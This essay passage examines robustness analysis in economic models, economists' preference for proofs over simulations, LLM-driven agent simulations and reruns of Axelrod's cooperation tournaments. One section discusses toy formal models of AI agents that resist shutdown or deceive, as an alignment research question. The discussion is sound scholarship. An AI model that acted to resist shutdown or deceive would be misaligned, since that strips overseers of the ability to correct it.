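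The principle might be an artefact of the equations, which assume, among other things, that prey can't hide. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), uses this assumption to show how a robustness check works. Modellers keep the core assumption that predators reduce the prey and prey increase the predators, but give the prey some cover. If ten prey are always out of reach, the same numbers give a steady state of 70 prey and about 47 predators without the poison, and 90 prey and about 34 predators with it. The populations differ but the principle still holds, so it did not depend on prey having nowhere to hide.

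*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that much of theoretical economics consists of such checks, though economists don't always call them robustness analysis. It divides a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism under study, Galilean assumptions remove other causes that might interfere with it, and tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. The economist keeps the model's core fixed and tries to derive the same result with different sets of tractability assumptions. A result that holds for one set and fails for another may be an artefact of the mathematics.

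Their main case is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry concentrates in one place. It has two identical regions, with farm workers who cannot move between them and factory workers who can. Firms benefit from producing on a large scale and from being near their customers, which draws them together, but competition and the need to supply the farm workers push them apart. Krugman found that industry concentrates in one region when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. He avoided modelling a transport industry by assuming that part of each shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg.

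Later economists replaced the melting goods with linear transport costs and used a different formula for consumers' preferences. Others changed the formula for production. The main result survived each time. It broke down when Ottaviano and Thisse gave farm goods a transport cost too, since industry could then stay spread out even when manufactured goods were cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this revealed a further cause rather than a flaw in the original mechanism, because Krugman had deliberately excluded the influence of farm transport costs. That seems right, although someone using the model to predict where factories will go would still get the wrong answer if they ignored the cost of shipping farm goods.

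### What the variants have in common

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Modellers never replace all their false assumptions, so the remaining ones may be producing the result. In one of their examples, a model of how forests change over time, Henry Horn checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one but left other false assumptions unchecked. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspected that many results are robust only because every variant comes from the same modelling framework. Economists who always assume that markets reach equilibrium, for example, can vary the formulas within that framework indefinitely without testing the equilibrium assumption.

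Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, put part of the worry as a dilemma. When a modeller replaces a suspicious assumption, the replacement is either true, in which case robustness analysis was unnecessary, or another idealization, in which case the worry remains.

Kuorikoski and colleagues had already described a third possibility that the dilemma leaves out, which is to replace an assumption with a more general one. Suppose a model assumes that one quantity rises in direct proportion to another, and someone later proves the same result for every relationship in which the two rise together. The new assumption covers the true relationship, even if nobody knows what that is, as long as it is an increasing one. This is much better than replacing one false formula with another. But many tractability assumptions are made because nobody can do the mathematics without something like them.

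In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni agreed with their critics that robustness analysis is no substitute for data and cannot rescue a model whose core assumptions are unrealistic. They rejected the demand that modellers remove every falsehood, since only reality is free of them. They shared the concern about common frameworks "at least to some extent", and pointed to a good response, Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman's reproduction of the Volterra principle in agent-based models of individual predators and prey. Those models also make false assumptions, but of a very different kind from those in equations for whole populations. Reproducing a result in such a different model is a much harder test than trying another equation, which is one reason to use simulations alongside proofs.

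To support confidence in results that several models agree on, Kuorikoski and colleagues drew on the idea that it would be a remarkable coincidence for independent methods to agree on something false. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, tests this idea against a case where it works. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them very probably weighs 300 pounds, because that weight makes the scales agree. But the clustering of real factories has no causal influence on whether a theorem follows from an economist's equations, so the truth of a result does not by itself explain why the models agree on it.

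Harris also attacked the claim that the derivations are independent. All the variants contain the same core, so learning that one of them yields the result gives a modeller some reason to expect it from the next. Lehtinen, who co-wrote the argument Harris was criticizing, calls this objection cogent and now argues only that finding an assumption dispensable makes it somewhat more likely that the core is responsible, without making the result probable overall. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the same distinction and adds that high confidence requires showing independence for every false assumption.

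Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected even to the limited claim in 2025. They argued that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, and standard probability theory treats logical truths as certain from the start, so discovering one should not change anyone's confidence. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for reasoners who already know every consequence of their assumptions. No economist does, so finding out that the assumption of melting icebergs was unnecessary improves economists' understanding of the model. The case for applying the model to an actual economy still depends on evidence that the core assumptions hold there.

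### What an irrelevance argument for AI agents would need

A toy formal model of an AI agent usually leaves out the neural network's architecture (how its parts are arranged and connected), its training data, and the learning algorithm that adjusted its weights. To show that these omissions are harmless, someone would have to demonstrate that the behaviour of interest stays the same when all three vary. Nobody has done this for resistance to shutdown, deception or the other behaviour that most worries alignment researchers. Anyone who claims that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of (its substrate) is also claiming that a detail does not matter, and needs the same kind of support.

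Proofs can show that some left-out details do not matter. The proof in the three-outcome shutdown example holds whichever continuous reward distribution we choose, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues also cover many different rewards. But all these proofs assume an optimal agent. The simple learner in the shutdown example did not follow the theorem, which shows that the learning algorithm can matter.

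Fisher's model is probably a better guide here than the lattice gas, since AI researchers have no accepted procedure for averaging away the details of a training run. An argument like Fisher's might start from the premise that training makes whatever earns more reward more common, regardless of the network or the algorithm. We would then have to show that this pressure leads to the same behaviour in every case. Fisher identified the point at which selection balances, but developers may stop training well before it reaches such a point. Two networks could also earn the same reward in training through different habits, and then act differently in new situations.

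Another difficulty is that universality arguments often concern typical behaviour, while alignment researchers also worry about rare failures. After four steps of the coin procedure, the excess kurtosis is only −0.125, so the distribution is already close to a bell curve. But it describes the total of 16 coins divided by 4, which cannot exceed 4, whereas a value drawn from a true bell curve exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. A detail that hardly affects typical behaviour can therefore determine whether a rare event is possible.

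Researchers could also test robustness experimentally by training agents with every combination of five architectures, five sets of training data and five learning algorithms. A behaviour that appeared in all 125 agents would be much harder to dismiss as a quirk of one network. If it appeared only with certain algorithms, researchers would learn that it depends on the algorithm. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection would still apply if all the agents learned in the same small artificial world and faced the same test. In that case, changing the world should take priority over adding a sixth architecture.

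## Why have many economists trusted proofs more than simulations?

Theoretical economists care a great deal about robustness, which is often easier to check on a computer than on paper because the modeller can change a number and run the program again. Yet Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, found that these economists rarely use simulations. A search of the five most prestigious economics journals for papers with "simulation" in the title returned 47 results in one database and 112 in another, and a good share of them were about statistical methods. Many of the papers dated from the 1960s, when simulation was new, so the method wasn't slowly catching on.

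Research on a voting puzzle suggests that subject matter doesn't explain economists' preference for proofs. When voters rank three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Researchers have used both proofs and simulations to study how often this happens. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski note that most of the simulation papers appeared in political science journals, while the proofs appeared in economics journals or journals of formal methods.

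### Computing a model and simulating a process

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue that economists accept using computers to compute but resist using them to simulate. Computing means working out the consequences of an existing mathematical model, such as the prices that would follow from a new tax. A simulation instead imitates the economy itself. The economist creates artificial agents, gives them rules and a market, and watches what happens.

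A small farm market shows the difference. At a price of £p, buyers want 120 − p tonnes of grain. Farmers plant a year ahead, and together they grow two tonnes for every £1 of the price they expect. An economist computes the equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change their plans, by assuming that farmers correctly predict the price. Demand then equals supply when 120 − p = 2p, so the price is £40.

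To simulate the same market, the economist has to decide how farmers predict the price. Suppose they expect last year's price, which was 41. They grow 82 tonnes, which sell at 38. The next year they grow 76 tonnes, and the price is 44. Over the following years the price goes to 32, 56, 8 and 104, and then the farmers grow 208 tonnes, more than buyers would take even if it were free. The equilibrium at 40 exists throughout, but the market never reaches it. If farmers instead expect the average of the last two prices, starting from 41 in both years, the price repeats 38, 41, 41 forever. If they average the last three, it settles at 40.

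Economists call this the cobweb model, and they can analyse it with algebra. Algebra helps much less if ten thousand farmers have different memories, debts and neighbours, and simulation may then be the only option.

Velupillai and Zambelli (2015), in *Simulation, computation and dynamics in economics*, hold that every simulation of a dynamical system (one whose state changes over time according to a rule) is a computation, and that every computation is a dynamical system. That leaves no sharp division between simulation and computation. They are right about the machine, which does arithmetic in both versions of the farm market. But Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's distinction depends on whether the program is supposed to be faithful to a set of equations or to a market, so the same run can be a computation in Velupillai and Zambelli's sense and a simulation in Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's.

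Velupillai and Zambelli make a more damaging point about the computing that economists do accept, which is that a mathematician can prove a solution exists without providing any way to find it. Their example is Peano's theorem, which guarantees at least one solution for a broad class of differential equations. For some of those equations, no program could calculate a solution, even on an ideal computer with unlimited time. An economist therefore can't always say that the computer is just calculating the numbers for a solution already proved to exist. Velupillai and Zambelli complain that neither standard general equilibrium computations nor agent-based models account for this mathematics, so their argument favors neither side.

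### The perfect model

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski attribute economists' resistance to simulations to an ideal they call the economists' perfect model, which captures a few important relationships in simple, exact mathematics and leaves out everything else. On this view, economists understand a phenomenon when they can derive it from a few principles, chiefly rational choice and equilibrium. Economists sometimes say they would rather be exactly wrong than vaguely right, because others can see what to change in an exact model. By convention, anyone who objects to an unrealistic assumption should offer a new model that shows what happens without it.

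Theorems suit this way of working because an economist can take a proved result from one paper and use it in another, confident that its terms still mean the same thing. Few people reuse simulation results like this. One of the two authors recalls a graduate course on the first welfare theorem, which states that markets meeting certain conditions are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The students learned to use the theorem mainly to predict how models that met most but not all of the conditions would behave. They did not discuss whether they could learn anything about the world from it.

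Economists tolerate agents who are less than fully rational. They took up evolutionary game theory, in which agents can follow crude rules, and Lehtinen and Kuorikoski think economists did so because it still let them prove theorems. Many economists complain that a simulation is a black box, yet they use statistical software every day without reading its code. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski conclude that simulation has practical problems, but not ones serious enough to justify rejecting it. They attribute the rest of the resistance to a belief that you understand a result only if you can derive it yourself.

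That fits the evidence well, although counting titles can't show anyone's motives. A blog post, *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), gives a simpler explanation. Agent-based modelling forces theorists to state exactly what they mean, which is a great advantage in a field where people argue in prose, but economists already had mathematics for that. Both explanations could be true. Whether the economists were right to be wary depends on how good their objections are.

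### The case against simulation

Critics most often object that agent-based models have too many free parameters, meaning numbers the modeller can adjust. In the farm market, changing the farmers' memory from one year to three turned a collapse into a stable price. A modeller with a dozen such numbers can match almost any data, so a good match proves little. Modellers can rarely test every combination of values. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one run per second.

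A related objection is that nothing determines how the simulated agents should behave. Agents can be perfectly rational in roughly one way but can fall short in endlessly many, a problem that the economist Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Traders who try to guess what other traders are guessing face an endless regress, which modellers end by assuming an equilibrium that fixes what everyone does. Assuming optimality likewise fixes what agents do in toy formal models of AI. Without that assumption, the modeller has to choose a learning rule, as with the simple learner in the shutdown example.

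Equilibrium helps less than this suggests when a model has many equilibria, as models with varied agents often do. Theorists proved that a huge range of strategies in repeated games could be in equilibrium, which left them little idea of what players would do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod turned to computer tournaments in the early 1980s partly for this reason.

Critics also say that a simulation produces only isolated examples, whereas a theorem comes with a statement of where it applies. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski reply that a full enough table of results can contain essentially the same information as a formula, so economists prefer the formula only because it is shorter and easier to grasp. This overstates what simulation can do, because a table covers only the values someone tried, while a proof like the one in the shutdown example also covers cases nobody would think to include.

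Opacity is the hardest of these objections to assess, because people mean several things by it. Often many different settings produce the same output, so a successful run doesn't reveal which part of the model was responsible. A careful experimenter can sometimes find out by changing one setting at a time. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe a 1999 stock market simulation by Blake LeBaron, Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer, in which artificial traders forecast prices with sets of rules and periodically dropped the rules that did worst. When the traders revised their rules slowly, the market stayed close to an equilibrium the researchers had already derived on paper. When the traders revised their rules quickly, the market never settled and showed patterns familiar from real markets, such as turbulent periods that persist. Changing one number showed that the speed of learning made the difference.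 Isolating a cause this way is much harder when a result depends on several parameters at once.

Simulation code can also be hard to understand because it is long and usually badly explained, and in 2007 journal referees did not routinely check it. Two programming mistakes can cancel each other out and go unnoticed for years. Economists were sensible to distrust a simulation whose code no outsider had inspected, though the remedy is to inspect the code.

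### Growing the pattern from individual rules

Joshua Epstein, who built some of the best-known artificial societies with Robert Axtell in the 1990s, makes the most ambitious defence of simulation. He holds that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have "grown" it, which means showing how individuals following their own rules could produce it. The farm market shows why this demand is appealing. The equation identifies 40 as the only price at which everyone's plans fit together, but it gives no reason to think the market will reach that price.

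Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe each run as a "sufficiency theorem", meaning that if the agents start in given states and follow given rules, they will reach a particular set of states after a given number of interactions. Most runs are deterministic once the programmer has fixed the starting point and the seed for the random numbers, so each one establishes a result with certainty, but only for a single case. Many runs with different seeds show how far the result extends.

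As Lehtinen and Kuorikoski point out, Epstein accepts that growing a pattern in a simulation provides only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the pattern could have arisen. Axtell and Farmer print a run of Schelling's segregation model beside a map of Buffalo, New York, drawn from the 2010 census, and remark on the similarity. But a map of a city segregated by discriminatory lending would look much the same.

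Epstein's demand is also too strong to apply to every explanation. Fisher explained the sex ratio without following any population from one generation to the next, and individual histories would add nothing to his explanation. The demand is more reasonable when nobody has shown that the system moves towards its equilibrium, as in the farm market.

The case for simulation is strongest where agents differ and keep adjusting to each other. Axtell and Farmer report that in most agent-based models, individuals keep changing their behaviour while the overall statistics stay stable. Analysis limited to states in which every individual has stopped adjusting can't capture this. Simulation also has practical uses. The Nasdaq stock exchange's managers had an agent-based model built to assess a switch to decimal prices before making it, and governments now routinely use such models to plan for epidemics.

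### Does simulation raise a new philosophical problem?

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, think that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems" and that some philosophers have exaggerated in claiming that simulation calls for a new philosophy of science. Simulations create artificial worlds, they say, but so do biologists who experiment on mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in humans. In both cases researchers study a stand-in and then have to justify applying what they learn to the target.

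They also consider a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. If someone locks the hinge, the equation of motion can be solved on paper. If the hinge is free, only a computer can produce the numbers. The symbol for the hinge's angle still refers to the same angle, so needing a computer doesn't change how the equation relates to the pendulum. Schelling's experience supports them. Axtell and Farmer report that after working with coins, he had his segregation model programmed at the RAND Corporation and felt that he had learned little new. The doubts about whether his coins represent Chicago apply equally to the program.

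Frigg and Reiss concede that simulations raise one new difficulty. If a model with an exact solution fails to match the data and the algebra is correct, one of the model's assumptions is wrong. When a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions or the method of calculation, and researchers often cannot test the two separately. Even a success may come from two errors that cancel out. This is a form of what philosophers call the Duhem problem, in which a failed prediction shows that something in a set of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Frigg and Reiss agree that it is new for the problem to arise inside a model, before any question about measurements.

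This concession matters more for agent-based models than for pendulums. A programmer simulating a pendulum can check the code against an equation. In many agent-based models, the code is the only complete statement of the model, so it can be checked only against a looser description of what the modeller intended. Axtell and Farmer say that modellers usually make this check informally, because formal methods are impractical for all but trivial cases. Economists therefore had a reason to be more careful with programs than with equations, although Frigg and Reiss are right that applying a model to its target is an old problem, and it is probably still the bigger one.

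### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Proof still dominates economics. Axtell and Farmer counted the theorems and similar formal statements in January issues of the *American Economic Review* and found none in 1946, 6 in 1976, 20 in 1996 and 45 in 2016. They acknowledge that mainstream economists rarely use agent-based models, although their survey appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, one of the profession's leading journals. They present agent-based modeling mainly as a complement to conventional theory, and expect evidence to settle which is better where the two compete.

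Forecasting is one way to get such evidence, but agent-based models used to have few forecasting successes. Modellers mostly reproduced broad patterns, such as booms and crashes, that many different models can produce. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built a model of Austria with one agent for each of its roughly 8.8 million people, as well as its firms and public bodies. To limit the number of free parameters, they took most parameters directly from official statistics or calculated them from the national accounts.

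Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs to get forecasts up to 12 quarters ahead. They compared its errors with those of several other models. An autoregression (AR) predicts each quantity only from its own previous values. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the previous values of several quantities, and an error-correction model also allows for long-run links between them. The main theoretical model in the comparison was a standard equilibrium model of the kind central banks use. The table gives typical errors for GDP, in units of about one per cent. The last three rows are calculated from the percentage differences Poledna and colleagues report.

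| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Equilibrium model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model's error at 12 quarters is 49% lower than the VAR's, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.50), and the VAR was a weak benchmark. The agent-based model did 2.7% worse than the much simpler AR. The test could hardly have distinguished the better models anyway, because the whole period contains only three non-overlapping stretches of 12 quarters. Poledna and colleagues also used revised statistics that forecasters at the time would not have had.

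The differences were clearer for interest rates and real estate. At 12 quarters, the equilibrium model's errors on interest rates were nearly three times the AR's, while the agent-based model roughly matched the AR. For the real estate sector, the agent-based model's error at 12 quarters was 271% higher than the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues had expected poor forecasts there, because the official figures depend heavily on how statisticians estimate rents.

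The claim that an agent-based model can now compete with standard ones is fair, and it answers the objection that such models can only be tuned to fit the past. The model's forecasting performance is weaker evidence that its mechanisms are right. Its simulated firms and households use an autoregression to form their expectations of growth, and those expectations drive much of the model's growth over two or three years. This may partly explain why its GDP forecasts were so close to those of the AR model. A later paper, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), adds housing markets and other features to the model.

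### Agents built from language models

Critics have long complained that simulated people are too simple. In 2023 researchers tried to fix this by filling a small artificial town, much like the game *The Sims*, with characters run by a language model. Such agents usually have a written personality, a store of memories and a routine for making plans. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), an early survey, welcomed the approach as a way to replace simple rules with humanlike agents.

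Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed how researchers had validated 35 such simulations, meaning how they had checked that the models represent the real world accurately enough for their purpose. Many had asked only whether the behaviour was believable. The judges were paid online workers, the researchers themselves, or other language models. In one study, people tried to tell artificial Reddit conversations from real ones. A simulation that passes this test produces humanlike text, but its agents might still spread a rumour much faster or slower than people do.

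Comparing a simulation with human data can be more informative. One team reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike influences later readers, and found that its agents followed the herd more than people do. A modeller could try to correct or allow for a specific error like this.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models will probably make validation harder. It is virtually impossible to work out why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models asked to play members of a social group often produce exaggerated stereotypes. Their training data may also include the outcome that a simulation is supposed to reproduce. In one study, agents played countries in conflict and the researchers compared the resulting alliances with the historical ones, which the language model's training data very probably described. The review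 appeared in a journal in November 2025 under a new title, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

Larooij and Törnberg's argument is convincing. Interactions between agents can be hard to understand even when each agent follows simple rules, as in Schelling's model, and language models make the agents themselves hard to understand too. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds the concern that the agents may behave too much alike, which would remove one of the main reasons for simulating individuals. Larooij and Törnberg finished their search in March 2025, and newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still need human data to check.

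Some of these problems disappear when the simulation is meant to study a group of AI agents, such as language models that negotiate with each other or divide up a job. Stereotypes about people then matter much less, because the simulated agents are examples of the thing under study. The researcher still has to show that the agents behave in the artificial setting as they would in the real one, and that findings about one language model also apply to its successor.

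## What happened when famous simulations of cooperation were checked?

Simulations of cooperation are a good test of whether economists' wariness is justified, because other researchers later reran several of the best-known ones or compared them with proofs. Some results held up, but others depended on details that the modeller had barely mentioned.

Most of these simulations use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so in a single game two rational players both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

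The same reasoning applies if they play 200 rounds and know it. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The argument fails if nobody knows which round will be the last.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Game theorists still disagreed about how to play the repeated game, so Axelrod asked people to send in programs and had them play each other. *Evolving New Strategies* (Axelrod, 1987) describes a first tournament with 14 entries and one program that moved at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each game lasted 200 rounds and Axelrod repeated the whole tournament five times. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

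In *Agent-based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines* (2006), Axelrod recalls expecting the winner to be complicated, like the best chess programs, but Tit for Tat, the simplest program in the contest, won. The entrants knew the length of the games and had an explanation of the argument for always defecting, yet nobody entered a program that did so.

Tit for Tat won again in the second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants had seen the earlier results but did not know how long the games would be.

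Tit for Tat won the tournament without ever outscoring an opponent. It drew or narrowly lost its games, but earned high scores with programs that cooperated. Over 151 rounds, the average length in the second tournament, it loses to a program that always defects by 150 points to 155. But two copies of Tit for Tat get 453 points each, while two programs that always defect get 151 each.

Axelrod then simulated evolution by letting high-scoring programs become more common in each generation, and Tit for Tat became the most common. He concluded that a successful strategy should be nice (never the first to defect), ready to retaliate, forgiving, and clear enough for others to understand. He applied these conclusions to many human conflicts, including the informal truces between trenches in the First World War.

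### What the folk theorem already covered

In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (1998) objected to the praise Axelrod received for supposedly discovering that selfish players can sustain cooperation. Several game theorists had proved this in the early 1950s, in a result called the folk theorem. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives a version of the theorem that applies when another round is likely enough. Every possible pair of average payoffs can then arise in equilibrium, provided both players get at least the mutual-defection payoff.

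A strategy called Grim, for example, cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If each round has a probability d of being followed by another, a player who always cooperates with Grim expects 3/(1 − d) points in total. A player who defects from now on gets 5 points once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. Axelrod's announced rules for the second tournament gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so d was about 0.997. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are players using many strategies in between.

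The theorem therefore showed that cooperation was possible, but not that it would happen. Binmore credited Axelrod with directing attention to evolution as a way of choosing among the equilibria, which became the standard approach. He was much less impressed by the case for Tit for Tat, which made up only a little more than a sixth of the population at the end of the evolutionary simulation. Tit for Tat came out most common in five of the six starting mixtures of programs that Axelrod tried, but only about a quarter of the time when Bruce Linster explored the possible starting mixtures systematically. Linster also started from all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can follow, and the unforgiving strategy Grim usually took more than half the population.

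John Nachbar also used theory to find a mistake. Axelrod had run the evolutionary simulation with games of fixed length, in which cooperation would die out if every possible strategy were present. The mistake was harmless because none of the 63 programs exploited the end of the game. Linster got similar results with endless games.

Hoffmann's *Twenty Years on* (2000) reviewed studies that changed seven of Axelrod's assumptions, such as how much players remember, whom they meet and how often they make mistakes. Cooperation evolved under a wide range of conditions, though often through strategies other than Tit for Tat that also reward cooperation and punish defection. Even in Axelrod's own evolutionary simulation, such strategies made up about 75% of the final population. Hoffmann's more favourable verdict is compatible with most of Binmore's criticism because it supports reciprocity in general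 rather than Tit for Tat in particular.

Niceness has less support. Axelrod later ran a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies by mixing and mutating successful ones, against eight fixed opponents chosen to represent the second tournament. In 11 of 40 runs it produced strategies that did substantially better than Tit for Tat by defecting first and exploiting one of the opponents. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would last, because in an evolving population they would wipe out the players they exploited. Binmore reports that Daniel Probst ran much longer simulations in which such "mean" strategies eventually won. The simplest of them defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two copies playing each other defect once and cooperate from then on, so Probst's result counts against niceness but not against cooperation.

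No strategy wins permanently if mutation can produce any other strategy. In a population of Tit for Tat players, players who always cooperate do just as well and can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who always defect can invade by exploiting them. García and van Veelen explain that a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium in the repeated game, and their simulations agree with the proof.

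### Rerunning the second tournament

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 programs working again. The code that ran the tournament had been lost, as had all the entries to the first tournament. Axelrod wrote that each pair played five games but gave the lengths of only four, so Knight and colleagues worked out the fifth from the reported average.

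Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's 1980 tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won 31%. Tit for Tat, the original winner, was therefore the most likely one, but different random numbers could easily have produced another. The original runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, fell to twelfth place. Its code did not reset a count of the opponent's cooperative moves between games. Knight and colleagues corrected this, but could not tell whether the error had affected the 1980 result.

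Next they added strategies from a modern collection. Tit for Tat was hard to beat while the 1980 programs made up most of the field, but in a tournament of 272 strategies, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers had trained most of the strategies above it by computer rather than writing them by hand.

Mistakes also hurt Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and their average score drops from 3 to 2.5. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program came tenth in a field of the original entries, ahead of Tit for Tat. Axelrod had tried a 1% chance of misreading the opponent's move in the first tournament, and Tit for Tat still won. That test was therefore a poor guide to other sets of opponents and other kinds of error. He later said he would recommend adding a little generosity or contrition.

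Tit for Tat did win the second tournament, but against opponents that suited it unusually well. Knight and colleagues note that many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

### The norms model

In 1986 Axelrod published a simulation of how groups enforce norms. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe its rules in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and report what happened when they rebuilt it. Each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. Agents take turns getting an opportunity to defect. Each opportunity has a randomly drawn chance of being seen by any other agent, and the agent defects if its boldness is greater than that chance. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Each witness punishes the defector with a probability equal to the witness's vengefulness, and each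 punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the witness. After four rounds, agents with high scores leave two offspring, those with low scores leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations change the offspring's traits.

Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would usually collapse, because agents score higher when they leave the punishing to others. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations each.

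Axelrod's second version added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does nothing. The costs are the same as before, and the same vengefulness determines whether an agent punishes. This time the norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

Here Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm almost always held after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but usually collapsed over a million. Part of the explanation is that the model is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Mutation can turn any population into any other in one step, though most such jumps are extremely unlikely. The proportion of time the model spends in each state in the long run therefore doesn't depend on where it started, so favourable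 initial conditions can't protect the norm forever. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note, adds that the starting point could matter without mutation, because a population of identical agents would then never change.

The Markov chain argument does not show which outcome is more common. With 64 possible strategies for each of 20 agents, there are about 10³⁶ states, too many to calculate the answer directly, so Galan and Izquierdo estimated it by simulation and used a simplified mathematical version of the model to understand the result.

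Suppose everyone always punishes, and an agent can defect with a chance s of being seen by each of the 19 others. By defecting, it gains 3 points and expects to lose 19 × 9 × s = 171s from punishment. Every other agent loses 1 point from the defection and expects to lose 2s by punishing it. Selection favors agents that score higher than others, and defecting changes the defector's lead over each of them by (3 − 171s) + (1 + 2s) = 4 − 169s. This is positive only when s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so selection pushes boldness down to about that level.

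At such low boldness almost nobody defects, and vengefulness hardly affects scores, so it can drift down by chance until bold agents go mostly unpunished and the norm collapses. By the same arithmetic, raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 lifts the threshold to 11/169, or about 6.5%. More agents then defect, more witnesses fail to punish them, and others catch those witnesses often enough to keep vengefulness high. Galan and Izquierdo tested this in the full simulation, and the norm survived in almost every run.

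Other changes made the norm collapse sooner. One was cutting the mutation rate to a tenth, which gave vengefulness longer to drift undisturbed. Another was dividing by ten both the payoff lost by punishing a non-punisher and the payoff lost by being punished for not punishing. Galan and Izquierdo think these smaller losses are more realistic, since people rarely get as angry with someone who tolerates lateness as with the latecomer. They also tried three other ways of choosing which agents reproduce, all consistent with Axelrod's general idea. The results varied substantially, and under one method the norm almost always collapsed.

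The longest runs are open to the reasonable objection that no society lasts for a million generations under fixed rules, although the model doesn't specify how much real time a generation represents. That objection doesn't apply to the runs with changed payoffs, where the norm collapsed quickly. But the reversal is also open to question, because Axelrod's description is unclear about who reproduces when all the agents have the same score, and Galan and Izquierdo warn that their choice of rule for this case can significantly affect the long-run result. The model is therefore poor evidence that metanorms work and not much better evidence that they fail.

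Binmore had already called Axelrod's data on norms "woefully inadequate" in 1998. He and two colleagues ran half a million simulations of a related bargaining game and found that rounding numbers to ten decimal places was not accurate enough.

### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation in which cooperation survived even though the players had no memory. Players on a grid played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and then each copied the highest-scoring player nearby. Cooperators and defectors formed clusters that constantly changed shape, but for some payoffs the proportion of cooperators always settled at the same value. Having other cooperators as neighbours seemed to be enough to sustain cooperation.

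In Nowak and May's simulations, all the players updated at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, argued that this rarely happens in societies. They repeated one of the simulations on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the centre. When everyone updated together, they got Nowak and May's pattern. When players updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about 100 generations.

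The order matters because each update can change which strategy the neighbours copy next. Suppose Ann is about to copy Bob, and Bob is about to copy Carol. If they update together, Ann gets Bob's old strategy. If Bob goes first, he has a new strategy and a new score by the time Ann updates, so she may no longer copy him.

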